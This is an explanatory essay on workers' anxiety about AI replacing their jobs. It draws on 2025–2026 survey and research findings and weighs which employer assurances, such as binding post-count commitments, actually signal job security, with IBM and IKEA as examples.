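Jobs for the Future (JFF), an American nonprofit that works on employment and training, surveyed more than 3,000 people in November 2025. *Worker Anxiety Over AI Is Growing, and Employers Aren't Preparing Employees* (Reese, 2026) reports that 36 per cent of workers said they had the training and resources they needed to use AI in their jobs, down from 45 per cent a year earlier. Fifty-six per cent said their employer had never consulted them about how it used AI in their work.

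JFF's *AI Is Getting Real, But the Real Work Is Still Ahead* (2026) reports the same fall, from 45 to 36 per cent, in the share of workers who felt somewhat or very prepared to use AI, so both results probably come from the same question. The share whose employers offered AI training rose, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that employers were doing less. Workers may have felt less prepared because AI was changing faster than the training.

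Workers would learn more about their prospects from being consulted than from a course on writing prompts. An analyst who helps plan how her employer introduces AI may find out whether it wants to produce more reports or employ fewer analysts. Newcomers are the least likely to be consulted. Seventy per cent of workers with less than a year's experience said their employer had never consulted them.

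A nationally representative survey from the same month, reported in Liberty Street Economics' *Use of Gen AI in the Workplace* (2026), found even less training. In it, 15.9 per cent of workers said their employer offered AI training, while about 38 per cent considered it important to them. Among those without access to training, 61 per cent would not take any pay cut for an otherwise identical job that offered it. Of the workers who thought training was important, 68 per cent said it would make their job easier, and 39 per cent said few future jobs would be done without AI. Most people therefore don't seem to value training mainly as protection against displacement.

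They may be right. *Navigating the Digital Storm* (Liang and Wong, 2026) combines 96 studies of workers who felt that technology threatened their jobs, and argues that training in a single skill soon becomes outdated. Workers who were good at learning had less negative views of their jobs and remained more proactive. The results don't show whether training people in how to learn helps, because they compare workers who already differed in that ability.

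Using AI can reassure workers about the software but not about their jobs. *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (2026) reports that staff at an American state transport department who took part in a trial of generative AI became less concerned about accuracy and privacy, but more concerned about jobs and skills. This fits Hartley and colleagues' finding that people who use AI for more hours see a greater risk to their jobs. The department's managers could have explained how they expected to use the time AI saved, which staff couldn't learn from a demonstration of the software.

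### A sympathetic manager may have little say

Managers can protect their staff for a while by delaying AI. In the experiment by Merritt and colleagues, a video about displacement made managers less willing to adopt or promote AI. If managers acted on this reluctance, their teams would gain time but not necessarily security, because senior executives could overrule the managers or competitors using AI could take the company's customers.

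Merritt and colleagues also asked managers whether they would argue for hiring more people and against layoffs. The displacement video had essentially no effect on their answers. This result excludes managers who were unsure or would not feel comfortable voicing an opinion, so we can learn little from it about those who would like to defend their staff but are afraid to.

The same video made managers plan for fewer staff. This effect was clearest in the United States and among managers whose executives gave AI little support. It was smaller and not statistically significant among British managers, although the difference between the countries disappeared after adjustment for managers' circumstances. Managers who worry about displacement therefore won't necessarily support the workers who might be displaced.

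Before watching anything, more than half of the managers expected AI to support workers' jobs, and 13 per cent expected it mainly to displace people. A manager who tells her team that AI won't replace them is probably sincere, but she may not know what the finance director plans for next year. Her optimism is no more reliable a forecast than her team's fear.

### What an employer's assurance would need to contain

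A useful assurance limits what the employer can do. Suppose a company with ten analysts makes one of these statements in December 2026.

| What the company says | What it could still do |
|---|---|
| "We value our people." | Dismiss all ten |
| "AI will support you, not replace you." | Keep five, because each can now do twice as much |
| "Everyone will receive AI training." | Train all ten and then dismiss five |
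| "No compulsory redundancies because of AI before 2029." | Leave vacancies unfilled, or dismiss people and cite falling sales |
| "We will keep ten analyst posts until the end of 2028, or offer you another job here at the same pay." | Move analysts to work they dislike, or cut the posts in 2029 |

Only the last statement covers both the number of posts and what happens to the people in them. It would be stronger if it specified where the other jobs would be, whether the company could withdraw the offer in a financial crisis, and what the company would pay if it broke its word. The analysts would also need a way to enforce it, such as a clause in their contracts or a union agreement. Makridis treats managers' assurances about trying out AI as informal promises that a contract can't normally cover, so workers have to rely on trust.

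A temporary job guarantee can be valuable even though it doesn't change the risk after it ends. Liang and Wong found that workers who expected the threat to arrive later had less negative attitudes towards their employer and were less likely to withdraw from their work. Two guaranteed years would also give an analyst time to save money or retrain.

An assurance is evidence of security only if employers planning cuts are less likely to give it. Suppose 20 per cent of employers plan to cut analysts' jobs. Saying that staff are valued costs almost nothing, so 80 per cent of those employers say it, as do 90 per cent of the others. An analyst who hears it should lower her estimate that her employer plans cuts from 20 per cent to just 18:

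(0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 0.18

Now suppose that 30 per cent of employers with no planned cuts would sign a two-year commitment on the number of posts, but only 2 per cent of those planning cuts would. An analyst whose employer signs should lower her estimate of the chance that it plans cuts to under 2 per cent. If her employer refuses, she should raise the estimate only to about 26 per cent, because most employers with no planned cuts would also refuse in order to stay flexible.

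Employers also have a reason to reassure people whose jobs aren't safe. A company that intends to replace its analysts in a year still needs their work until then, and those who can most easily find other jobs may be the first to leave. The company's binding commitments are therefore better evidence of the analysts' job security than its reassurances.

For decades, IBM avoided layoffs and was known for offering lifelong employment. When its business deteriorated, it first cut tens of thousands of jobs through early retirement and voluntary departures, then abandoned its no-layoff practice in the early 1990s. An employee who trusted the practice in 1970 would have been right for two decades, but one who joined in 1990 would have been right only briefly, because the practice depended on the company's profits.

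IKEA is a more encouraging example. Reuters reported in 2023 that the company's AI chatbot had handled about 47 per cent of customers' enquiries to its call centres over two years, and that IKEA had trained 8,500 call-centre workers as interior design advisers since 2021. This is better evidence than a general promise to retrain people, because the workers had other work to move to. The retraining worked while IKEA could sell more design advice, but an accountancy firm whose clients don't want more advice may have no equivalent job to offer.
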